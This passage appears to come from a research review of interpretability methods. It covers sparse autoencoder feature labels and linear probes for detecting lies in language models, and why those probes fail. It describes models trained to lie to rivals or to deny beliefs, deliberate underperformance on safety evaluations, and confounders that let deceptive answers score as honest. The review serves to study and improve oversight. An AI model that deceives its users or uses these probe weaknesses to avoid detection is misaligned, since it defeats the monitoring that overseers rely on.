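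Features that recurred in more SAEs had higher label scores on average, but a high score does not guarantee that a feature will recur. One feature had the label "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" and a score of 0.865, but its match in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and a label about character fragments inside longer words.

Changing an SAE's size also changes its features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features. The larger SAE had 657 features with no close match in the smaller one, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstructions, so the smaller SAE had been missing information.

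A feature's label can be unstable even if the feature is not, because the label depends on which examples researchers use. Yan and colleagues propose resampling the examples 100 times, relabeling the component each time, and reporting the set of labels that covers at least 95 of the runs. They tried this only on neurons in an image model, where one labeling method gave noticeably more consistent results than another. The same check on an SAE feature would help researchers separate doubts about the label from doubts about the feature.

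The strongest reply to the instability results is that the features that fail to recur matter least. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. Most features were either stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, or unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Because unstable features are active less often, the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones, but removing the stable features still damaged the SAE's reconstructions and the model's predictions far more. The unstable features also had more superficial labels. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

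The unstable features of different SAEs also occupied largely the same subspace, so that subspace may be real even if the individual features are not. Gerasimov and colleagues then pooled features from several runs and built a new SAE from the ones that recurred most often. It was more stable than an ordinary SAE and reconstructed activations almost as well.

They compared only decoder directions and used a smaller SAE, so their 75% is not directly comparable with the 42% and 30% that Paulo and Belrose found. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) found that fewer than 2% of features recurred across three runs for Pythia 70M. Adding a penalty on large weights raised the share to about 35%. The penalty also eliminated roughly 90% of the features, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in one setting, so the number of shared features rose much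 less, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that training a smaller SAE from the start would give much of the same benefit. Recurrence therefore depends heavily on how researchers train the SAE, so they need to measure it for each SAE whose features they label.

### Random models and random dictionaries

If a label is supposed to describe what a model has learned, an untrained model should not produce equally good labels. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. Label scores were lower for the random copies than for the trained models at the smallest sizes, but similar at larger sizes. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

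This control suggests that features from random networks can score well because a random network still processes each token consistently. A feature can therefore detect the word "lion" even if the network has learned nothing about lions. Features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, while features in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A label such as "the word *lion*" can be accurate for both random and trained networks, so a high score is not evidence that the network learned to compute the feature. Similarly, a probe's high accuracy may reflect memorized words.

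Korznikov and colleagues randomized the SAE instead of the model. In one baseline, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. This baseline's average label score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normally trained SAE. It also scored close to the trained SAE on three other standard tests, including one that involves editing facts about cities.

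This baseline is only partly random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so its learned part can be three quarters as long as its random part, and the encoder was trained without restriction. Stricter baselines did worse. With a completely random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. The experiment therefore shows that a large restriction on what an SAE can learn barely changes the usual scores, but not that a random dictionary is as good as a trained one.

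Korznikov and colleagues support their concern more directly with a test in which the true features were known. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 features and trained four kinds of SAE on them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, which keeps only its k largest activations on each input, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, it recovered 99.9% and the others almost none. They present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, which seems right given how differently the four designs performed.

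### Why a well-labeled feature may not steer the model

A label describes the inputs that activate a feature, whereas steering adds the feature's decoder direction to the model's activations. A feature that reliably detects kindness in a text need not make the model write more kindly. Jedryszek and Crook steered with 300 random features from their ordinary SAE and had a language model judge whether the output moved toward the labeled concept. It judged that the output had done so in only 6.3% of trials, and features with higher label scores were barely more successful (a correlation of 0.06).

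With the weight penalty, the success rate rose to 13.0% and the correlation to 0.14. But 115 of the 300 features sampled from that SAE had no valid description and were left out. Counting them as failures would reduce the success rate to 8%. The experiments also used the same steering strength for every feature, so some features may have failed only because they needed stronger steering.

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) selected features that were more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text and that affected the model's output. For each feature, they found the smallest steering strength that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, 88 of 100 features reached this threshold, at strengths from 2 to 10. In layer 36 of Gemma 2 9B, 46 of 100 did not reach it at any strength tested.

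Features with many similar directions nearby in the SAE needed less strength. The rank correlation between this crowding and the required strength was −0.55 in the strongest case (layer 20 of the larger Gemma model) and about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3 8B, crowding did not predict how much strength the responsive features needed.

The proposed explanation is that steering with one feature also pushes the model along its neighbors' directions. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.4, steering along one with a strength of 5 also moves the activation by 2 along the other. In the larger Gemma model, the neighbors of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with an estimated refusal direction as the neighbors of hard-to-steer features. This evidence is suggestive, but Khan and colleagues estimated the refusal direction by averaging the selected features themselves,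 and their keyword test detected only 57.5% of refusals in a validation sample.

If the explanation is right, successful steering is weak evidence for an individual feature's label, because neighboring features may have produced part of the effect. Steering evidence is already limited because quite different steering vectors can have similar effects on behavior. The study covers only refusal and did not measure side effects, so it cannot show whether a "refusal feature" changes only refusal.

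### A part of the model or a part of the dictionary

Attention heads and neurons are parts of the model, and they stay the same whatever method researchers use to study them. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are what Tian and colleagues call "learned approximations" of a model, so a feature's label could describe the model or only the dictionary that the SAE learned.

The model represented and used the fact that "short" starts with S, but the feature labeled "starts with S" was inactive because of a gap in the autoencoder's dictionary.

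A dictionary can also combine things that the model represents separately. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colors and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each color and shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine features, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with just one, which lowers the sparsity penalty. To look for such combinations in GPT-2, they trained a second SAE on the directions of the first. The second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. "Einstein" may correctly describe when that feature is active, but the model may not have a single unit for Einstein.

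Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a list of the features the model "truly" uses. Results from Gerasimov and colleagues suggest a less skeptical view of some features. If a feature reappears in nearly every run and removing it harms the model's predictions, its direction probably reflects something about the model and not just the SAE's starting weights. For unstable features, it may be better to label the subspace they share.

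A label that describes only the SAE's dictionary needs good precision and recall on a stated kind of text, and it should name the SAE, since another one may have no such feature. If the label describes the model, the feature should also recur across SAE training runs and sizes, it should not appear equally well in a randomized model, and interventions should show that the model uses it. Chanin and colleagues came close to this standard for first-letter features by comparing them with an independent probe and then ablating them. Without such checks, an active "deception" feature may be a reason to look more closely at an answer, but an inactive one is poor evidence that the answer is honest, because a more specific feature may have absorbed that kind of lie.

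## Deception probes tested against concepts that travel with lying

Researchers label sparse autoencoder features after training, but they choose a deception probe's label beforehand. They collect honest and deceptive examples and train a classifier to separate them, and the classifier uses whatever difference in the activations best separates the two groups. If the deceptive examples are also less probable, or more often involve role-play, the probe may learn to detect low probability or role-play instead of deception.

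### Building a deception probe

Many current probes follow a recipe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe its main version, which works roughly as follows:

1. Take a true statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Insert it as the model's reply to the prompt "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and again with "deceptive" in place of "honest".
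3. Drop the last five tokens, so that the reply stops at a point such as "The blue whale is the" and could still end truthfully or falsely.
4. Record the residual stream at the remaining tokens in one layer.
5. Train a logistic regression to predict which of the two prompts came before the reply.

The regression gives each activation h a probability of coming from the deceptive condition:

P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

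Training sets the vector w, the "deception direction", and the number b. To judge a new reply, researchers average its token scores and compare the average with a threshold. They often set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of the model's replies to ordinary requests.

None of these training examples contains a lie. Each is a true statement that the model did not write, cut off before the fact is complete. Natarajan and colleagues argue that the probe must learn the intention to deceive, because the words of the reply are the same in both conditions. But the label records only which instruction the model received. The researchers trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, facts, layers and tokens, and the choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts. This result is consistent with a probe that detects either intention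 or a type of instruction.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a second probe on role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive. They tested their probes on other kinds of deception, including concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), they reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for probes trained on contrasting instructions.

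The reported detection rate at a fixed threshold is less reliable. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) replicated the method in *Did you lie?* and found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of the average scores of whole replies. Correcting this lowered the share of deceptive replies that the probe caught in the role-play data from 96% to 73.2%. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so the correction does not affect the ranking results.

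### When two labels always agree

Jayabahu explains why a probe's success on familiar data cannot show what it has learned. In the experiment, a model has a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, which Jayabahu calls *perfect aliasing*. A probe trained only on conversations with allies could therefore be reading either one.

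The two readings make opposite predictions about conversations with rivals, where the correct move is to lie. For any probe trained only on allies, the two AUROCs on rival conversations must satisfy

AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(true bit)

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on conversations with allies scored 0.006 as a truth detector on the model's final layer, but a probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth, because the information was still present in that layer. The second probe had about twice as many examples, however, and it may only have read a copy of the true answer, which the prompt stated.

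Testing a probe on more data of the same kind does not reveal the problem. In Llama 3.1 8B, two probes were perfectly accurate on new conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

A similar ambiguity affects probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions. If a model lies at a rate d_h under the honest instruction and d_d under the deceptive one, and the two are equally common, the labels "received the deceptive instruction" and "lied" agree in a share of cases equal to

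½[(1 − d_h) + d_d]

If a model never lies under the honest instruction and lies 90% of the time under the deceptive one, labels for the instruction and labels for lying agree in 95% of cases. In one control, Jayabahu inserted replies that did not state the bit, so none could be a lie. Probes could still identify which instruction the model had received.

### Honest replies that resemble lies

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged that their probes can detect topics related to deception instead of deception itself, as Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, report. Gupta and colleagues tested this with replies that look deceptive but are not meant to fool anyone. They applied the two original probes for Llama 3.3 70B, one trained on instruction pairs and one on role-play, to scenarios such as these:

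- **Sarcasm.** The model completes a fact about the Mona Lisa by calling it "totally-not-overhyped".
- **"Wrong answers only".** The user proposes a game and asks for a false ending to a sentence about the Eiffel Tower.
- **Limited knowledge.** The model plays a medieval peasant, or an alien who has just arrived on Earth.
- **Recital.** The model plays an actor rehearsing a student's false excuse about a grandmother's surgery.
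- **Translation and paraphrase.** The model translates or rewords a lie from a creative writing scenario.

Every reply counts as honest, so any alarm is a false positive. Both probes had false-positive rates of 87 to 100% on sarcasm, wrong answers, recital and a set of counterfactual prompts. The rates were below 36% on the alien, translation and paraphrase sets. On the medieval peasant set, the rate was 96% for the role-play probe and 4% for the instruction-pair probe.

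The recital result is the strongest evidence against the label "intention to deceive", because an actor who reads out a line deceives nobody. "Falsehood probe" would not be a good name for the instruction-pair probe either, because it hardly reacted to the peasant's false but sincere belief that the human eye can see evil spirits in the dark.

The better results are harder to interpret. In the alien example that Gupta and colleagues print, the reply correctly names Russia as the largest country, so the probe has no falsehood to react to. Their translation and paraphrase examples end with a note about the rewording, and averaging over this honest text could have lowered the score. The exact rates also depend on the threshold, and Cooney and colleagues report that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found it to be unstable. A modest change in threshold would probably not fix false-positive rates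 near 100%, but it could change the intermediate rates considerably.

Gupta and colleagues also distinguish three levels of evidence. *Behavioral* evidence shows how often a model's outputs meet a stated definition, such as making false statements that increase its reward. *Functional* evidence shows that the behavior has a consistent effect, such as misleading users. *Causal-mechanistic* evidence shows what produces the behavior, and requires interventions and tests of other explanations. A study does not have to establish these in order, because it could identify a narrow mechanism without showing that the mechanism does harm. A high AUROC shows only that activations correlate with labels. Researchers would need causal-mechanistic evidence to claim that a probe has found the model's intention to deceive.

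### The same answers under two prompts

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, by von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), is the largest comparison of these probes. They tested whether probes detect falsehoods when a model plays an "anti-factual" persona, one whose beliefs contradict established facts. Of the 15 personas, five exist in the real world, such as a flat-earther, five come from fiction, such as a Party member from *1984*, and five come from history, such as a phrenologist. A short system prompt sets up each one, for example "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist."

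For each persona, the researchers collected about 100 yes-or-no questions on which its beliefs are wrong. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answered every question twice, once as the persona and once as a helpful assistant. For example, the conspiracy theorist says that the 1969 Moon landing was staged, and the assistant says that it was not. After a language model and then a human had checked the answers, 1,486 questions remained, for a total of 8,916 responses.

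Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the same model consistently says as an assistant with no reason to lie. They chose this definition because the user sees the same false content whether or not the model is playing a role, though one could object that an actor in a role is not lying.

In the first test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so all the true answers follow "You are a helpful assistant" and all the false ones follow a persona prompt. A probe that detected only which prompt was present would get a perfect score without any information about truth.

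The second test removes this cue by placing the same persona prompt before both answers. The conspiracy theorist's prompt comes before both the statement that the landing was real and the statement that it was staged. A probe that read only the prompt would give both answers the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B, averaged over the 15 personas. The paper refers to eight earlier probes but reports results for nine.

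| Probe | What its training examples contrast | Original prompts | Shared persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair | Honest and dishonest instructions before the same true facts | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Role-play | Characters who tell the truth and characters who deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| Self-description | "Yes" and "No" after "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 |
| Honesty-direction | Honest and untruthful instructions before the same true facts | 0.921 | 0.824 |
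| Follow-up | Answers to "Did you lie?" after honest and deceptive replies | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Contradiction | Replies that repeat or contradict information in the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| Plain-statement | True and false statements without chat formatting | 0.628 | 0.607 |
| Chat-statement | True and false statements as replies in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Helpful-AI | "Yes" and "No" after "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 |
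| New probe | Chat statements, plus answers that conflict with an instruction | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The instruction-pair, contradiction and chat-statement probes are from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and the follow-up probe is from Cooney and colleagues. The instruction-pair and follow-up probes did well with the original prompts but fell below chance with a shared prompt. The performance of the contradiction and chat-statement probes barely changed. In their training data, true and false replies came after the same kind of prompt, so the prompt could not have helped these probes learn the label.

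Losing the prompt cue cannot fully explain the probes' failure, because it would lower a score only to 0.5, and the follow-up probe scored 0.328. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the *assistant* prompt, the prompt also gave no information about truth, yet the instruction-pair probe scored 0.819 and the follow-up probe 0.991. The probes must therefore use something in the answers that accompanies truth when the model is an assistant but not when it plays a persona. One of the two answers was inserted text under the assistant prompt too, so the insertion alone is unlikely to explain the failure.

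### Likelihood, persona belief and compliance

Von Klinski and colleagues suggest three concepts that the probes might be detecting. A model trained to be honest usually assigns true answers a higher *likelihood* than false ones. True answers also usually match the beliefs of the *persona* the model is playing, because that persona is usually the assistant, and they usually *comply* with the model's instructions. For each concept, they built a dataset in which the link with truth is reversed.

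In the likelihood set, the model sees a quiz in which false answers earn a point and true ones earn nothing. After 16 rounds, most of them answered falsely, a false answer is more likely than a true one. The researchers checked that this held for all 100 pairs of answers.

In the persona belief set, the system prompt describes a character such as Nora, who privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt allows the reply to agree or disagree with Nora, so neither answer disobeys an instruction. The true answer, 42, contradicts Nora's belief.

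In the compliance set, the system prompt requires a particular answer format. For example, if the answer to 7 + 6 has to be in square brackets, the true answer is written "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false answer is written "[11]", which follows it.

The AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B show how well each probe ranked true answers above false ones.

| Probe | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
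|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Self-description | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| Honesty-direction | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Follow-up | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Contradiction | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Plain-statement | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Chat-statement | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Helpful-AI | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| New probe | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

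On compliance, eight of the nine earlier probes scored below chance, usually ranking a false answer in the right brackets above a true answer in the wrong ones. The self-description probe scored 0.956, but it tends to rank answers backwards. It scored 0.196 on the personas with their original prompts and 0.000 on persona belief, so its high score on compliance probably means that it follows compliance in the opposite direction.

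This pattern did not hold in every model. In Gemma 3 27B, the contradiction probe scored 0.989 on compliance. In Gemma 4 31B, the role-play probe scored 0.795, the follow-up probe 0.990, and the helpful-AI probe 0.970. A confounder that affects a probe in one model may therefore not affect a probe trained the same way in another.

Von Klinski and colleagues think that likelihood and compliance help to explain the failures under a shared persona prompt, where the false answer is both the one the model would naturally give and the one that stays in character. The scores on Llama only partly support this. The contradiction probe had the worst compliance score of all the probes, 0.032, but the best score of the earlier probes under the shared prompt, 0.901. The chat-statement probe also had a low compliance score and a high persona score. This may be because breaking a rule about brackets and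 speaking out of character are different kinds of non-compliance, and a probe could be sensitive to one but not the other.

### Training on answers that break instructions

The new probe is trained on the chat-statement probe's data, which consist of true and false statements about cities and Spanish words, some of them negated. Von Klinski and colleagues added statements about the symbols of chemical elements, and questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. For example, the system prompt is "No matter the question, always answer with No" and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both "Yes", labeled honest, and "No", labeled deceptive.

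In these added examples, the honest answer disobeys the instruction. It is also very unlikely, because the models assigned the false answer more than 99% of the probability split between the two answers. A probe that relied on compliance or likelihood would get every one of these examples wrong, so training pushes it toward some other difference.

Its perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are therefore not surprising, as the researchers say. The persona belief score is a little more informative because no training example describes a character's beliefs, but three earlier probes also scored 1.000 on that test.

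The persona results are stronger evidence, since the training data contain no conspiracy theorists or phrenologists. The new probe scored 0.980 with the original prompts and 0.976 with the shared one, compared with 0.885 for the chat-statement probe under the shared prompt. Most of that gain seems to come from the conflicting instructions, because a version without the chemical elements still scored 0.975. The difference between the two probes was much larger in Gemma 4, where the new probe scored 0.988 and the chat-statement probe scored 0.215.

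The new probe was also the only one that stayed at 0.900 or above in both persona tests on all three models. In Gemma 3, however, the contradiction probe scored higher under the shared prompt, at 0.934 against the new probe's 0.900. The new probe did worst on fictional personas, and its score for a wizard from the Harry Potter books fell to 0.693 in Gemma 3. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models may mix facts about well-documented fictional worlds with facts about the real one.

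The researchers designed the probe in response to failures on the same persona dataset they used to score it, so it still needs a test on data that played no part in its design. They also averaged AUROCs calculated separately for each persona. A probe could rank answers almost perfectly within every persona and still need a different threshold for each, whereas a monitor usually has to use a single threshold.

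### Failures that the confounder tests miss

The follow-up probe shows why passing a list of confounder tests is not enough. Its results differ between Llama and Gemma 4, and they contrast with those of the helpful-AI probe.

| Test | Follow-up, Llama 3.3 70B | Follow-up, Gemma 4 31B | Helpful-AI, Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.257 |
| Persona belief | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
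| Compliance | 0.141 | 0.990 | 0.970 |
| Personas, original prompts | 0.901 | 1.000 | 0.632 |
| Personas, shared prompt | 0.328 | 0.171 | 0.916 |

The three confounder tests are a poor guide to how a probe will do on the personas. In Llama, the follow-up probe failed only the compliance test, so from those results alone, compliance could reasonably explain its failure under the shared prompt. In Gemma 4, however, the probe passed all three tests and scored even lower under the shared prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably other confounders that nobody has identified. The helpful-AI probe failed two of the tests but scored 0.916 under the shared prompt.

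One possible explanation is that the follow-up probe detects lying from the persona's point of view. A conspiracy theorist who has just said that the Moon landing was real would have to answer "yes" to "Did you lie?". The persona belief test might miss this because it describes Nora's opinion without making the model speak as a committed believer. If so, the researchers chose the right concept but tested it in too mild a form.

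A failed confounder test is good evidence that a label is too broad. A pass rules out only the version of the confounding concept that was tested, and researchers keep finding new versions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) separated truth from what the user expects by asking the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement goes against the request. They also collected cases in which a model changed its answer to agree with the user. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had AUROCs of about 0.55 on these two sets. A single probe trained on all the sets did well on each of them. This shows that one direction can cover every set used in training, but not that it would cover a kind of lie missing from those sets.

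Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Geometry of Lies* that the wording of a reply can also be a confounder. They studied a dataset in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. For Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies are such denials. A rule that only checks whether a reply denies knowledge, without using activations, detects lies with an AUROC of 0.916.

To remove this cue, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all said exactly "I do not know the answer." They tested three main directions based on the difference between deceptive and honest personas. In Llama and Qwen, all three scored within the range of random directions. Another direction, based on the difference between questions the model can answer and questions nobody can answer, separated the lies from the honest replies in two of the four models, and narrowly in a third.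 The lies and the honest replies still answer different questions, which may confound this comparison.

Probe accuracy may also depend on how researchers get a model to lie. Most of these tests use a prompt, so the probe might be detecting the instruction, role or incentive that comes with the lie. Cooney and colleagues compared prompted lying with lying trained into models. From prompted to trained lying, median balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on lies and on honest replies) fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for the instruction-pair probe and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the follow-up probe. They then used prompts to produce one of the trained behaviors, in which the model denies knowing the user's gender. The follow-up probe reached 0.85 on this version, so fine-tuning probably caused its decline. The instruction-pair probe stayed near chance, which suggests that it could not detect this kind of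 lie, whether prompted or trained.

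## Whether deception is one construct

A probe that detects prompted lies but misses trained ones may be a poor measure of deception, or the two kinds of lying may have too little in common inside the model for any single probe to detect both. Researchers cannot decide between these explanations until they define deception. They use the word for at least four things: saying something false, saying something one believes to be false, trying to make someone believe something false, and obeying an instruction to deceive.

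### Four meanings and one transcript

Saying something false, saying something one believes is false, and trying to mislead can each occur without the others. A model that has learned a wrong date says something false without lying. An actor says things they know are false without trying to mislead the audience. A seller can mislead a buyer with a true statement, by saying that a car passed its last inspection and leaving out that the brakes have failed since.

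Formal definitions of lying usually combine several conditions. The one that comes out best in a survey, *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016), has three. Speaker i lies to addressee j about p if

i tells j that p, i believes that p is false, and i intends j to believe p.

A lie does not have to deceive anyone. Researchers who build probes often also drop the requirement that the speaker intend to deceive. Some follow a 2009 paper by the philosopher Don Fallis and say that an AI lies if it states something it believes to be false. Cooney and colleagues use a similar definition, but require the statement to be false as well. They also require the model to believe the contrary in the context where it lies, whereas some earlier work accepts a belief held in any context. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) look for "knowing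 falsehoods", statements the model believes to be false, whether or not they are. If a model wrongly believed that Sydney was Australia's capital and answered "Canberra", its answer would be a knowing falsehood despite being true.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) keeps intention in its definition of strategic deception, which is a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome.

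The conspiracy theorist persona from von Klinski and colleagues counts as deceptive under some of these definitions but not others. When a user asks whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, the model playing this persona replies that the government obviously faked it on a Hollywood set.

| Definition | Does the Moon-landing answer count? |
|---|---|
| False statement | Yes |
| Lie, judged by the model's belief in this context | Only if the model still believes the landing was real while it plays the role |
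| Lie, judged by the default assistant's belief | Yes, because as an assistant the model consistently says the landing was real |
| Strategic deception | Probably not, because nothing suggests that the model is trying to achieve something by misleading the user |
| Obeying an instruction to deceive | No, because the prompt asks for a persona and does not mention deceiving anyone |

A high probe score on this answer is therefore a correct detection under one definition and a false alarm under another.

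Even when a model's behavior misleads someone, it may not be strategic. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators passively, through its body shape. An opossum plays dead in response to a threat, but by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably closer to the opossum than to the poker player. To test this, researchers would have to change what Alice seems to believe and see whether the model adjusts its behavior.

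### What would count as a belief

Most of these definitions depend on what the model believes, which nobody can observe directly. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for counting a model's internal representation as belief-like. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires that the beliefs a probe reads from the model be mostly true on questions where we expect the model to know the answer. Otherwise they could not help explain why the model does well. But other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth on most usable datasets. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that were more than 80% accurate on common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40 and 60% when they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

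*Coherence* means that a model's beliefs should be consistent with one another and should not change when someone rewords a sentence. Researchers can test this without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent model should not believe both that it does and that it does not. Coherence is too weak on its own, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could also be coherent.

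*Uniformity* means that the same method should be able to read the model's beliefs on different subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against this from statements about cities, where the direction separating true from false can differ between affirmative and negated sentences. A model might track truth piecemeal, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them.

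*Use* means that the model relies on the representation to produce its answer. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If an experimenter changes its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" from true to false, the model should recommend something else. Use is harder to test in the case of deception, because an honest model and a deceptive one could use the same true belief to produce opposite answers.

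The criteria apply to beliefs at a single time. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a belief should be over a conversation, and the Moon-landing case depends on that.

Smith and colleagues take a more behavioral view, in which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict what the system does. Observers can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they know roughly what it wants. With a language model, they are unsure of both its goals and its beliefs. In ordinary conversation the model also only speaks, so observers have no other behavior to compare with what it says.

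### Why clear examples are hard to find

Smith and colleagues show how these problems affect real test cases. In one, a prompt told Gemini 2.5 Pro that it was a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini assured the president that all the documents were secure, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as if it were writing fiction. In scenarios from the same benchmark, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again.

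A different prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. This time the researchers found it very difficult to talk Gemini out of the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, so they think the original prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself. If they are right, Gemini was mistaken, not deceptive, when it said it was Qwen.

In a third case, the user asked a multiple-choice question and said that a correct answer would help build a weapon. Gemma 3 27B frequently gave a wrong answer, followed by a statement that the error was deliberate. A benchmark that scored only the chosen letter would count this as deception despite the disclosure.

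A model trained to call the sky green may have come to believe it, or may produce the words by reflex, so training a model to say false things does not ensure that it is lying. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They therefore trained 13 models of their own and kept only replies where the model's written reasoning showed the belief. They also checked whether some of the beliefs affected other tasks. For example, a model that secretly believes its user is a woman should choose feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French. On tests like this, models built from one base model acted on the intended gender in 60% of cases, and those built from the other did so in 78%.

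Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of check is circular. To show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers have to detect the lie in some other way, so their test sets cannot include lies that nobody knows how to detect.

### When truth and output coincide

Even when researchers know the facts exactly, they can confuse truth with what the model says. In the game Jayabahu studied, a model should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. If it plays without mistakes, there are four cases.

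| | Secret bit is 0 | Secret bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| An ally asks | Model says 0 | Model says 1 |
| A rival asks | Model says 1 | Model says 0 |

The truth and the model's output match throughout the ally row and are opposite throughout the rival row, so a probe trained only on the ally row could be detecting either one.

Training on both rows separates them. A linear probe that could read only the model's answer a and the speaker r (0 for an ally, 1 for a rival) would compute αa + βr and compare the result with a threshold t. To detect a secret bit of 1, it would need α > t when an ally asks and β > t when a rival asks. To avoid false alarms when the bit is 0, it would need 0 < t and α + β < t. No numbers satisfy all four conditions, because the first two make α + β greater than 2t, which is greater than t when t is positive. A linear probe that gets every case right must therefore use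 something else, such as the secret bit itself.

Jayabahu's probes got every case right when their training data included both rows, but this does not show that the models used the information. In the Gemma model that always lied to rivals, adding the probe's direction to the activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the layers and strengths tested, so there is little evidence so far that the direction meets the criterion of use. In another version, the prompt did not state the bit, and Gemma had to work it out by comparing two quantities. The probe was at chance up to layer 16 but became perfect in later layers, which makes it less likely that such probes only read a copy of the prompt.

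Despite this ambiguity, a probe trained on the ally row can follow the truth rather than the output. In two models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, such probes tracked the truth on rival conversations, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. Researchers can check which of the two a probe follows only if they have examples of the model speaking falsely, and a developer may have none from a model it has not yet caught lying.

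### Correlations between kinds of deception

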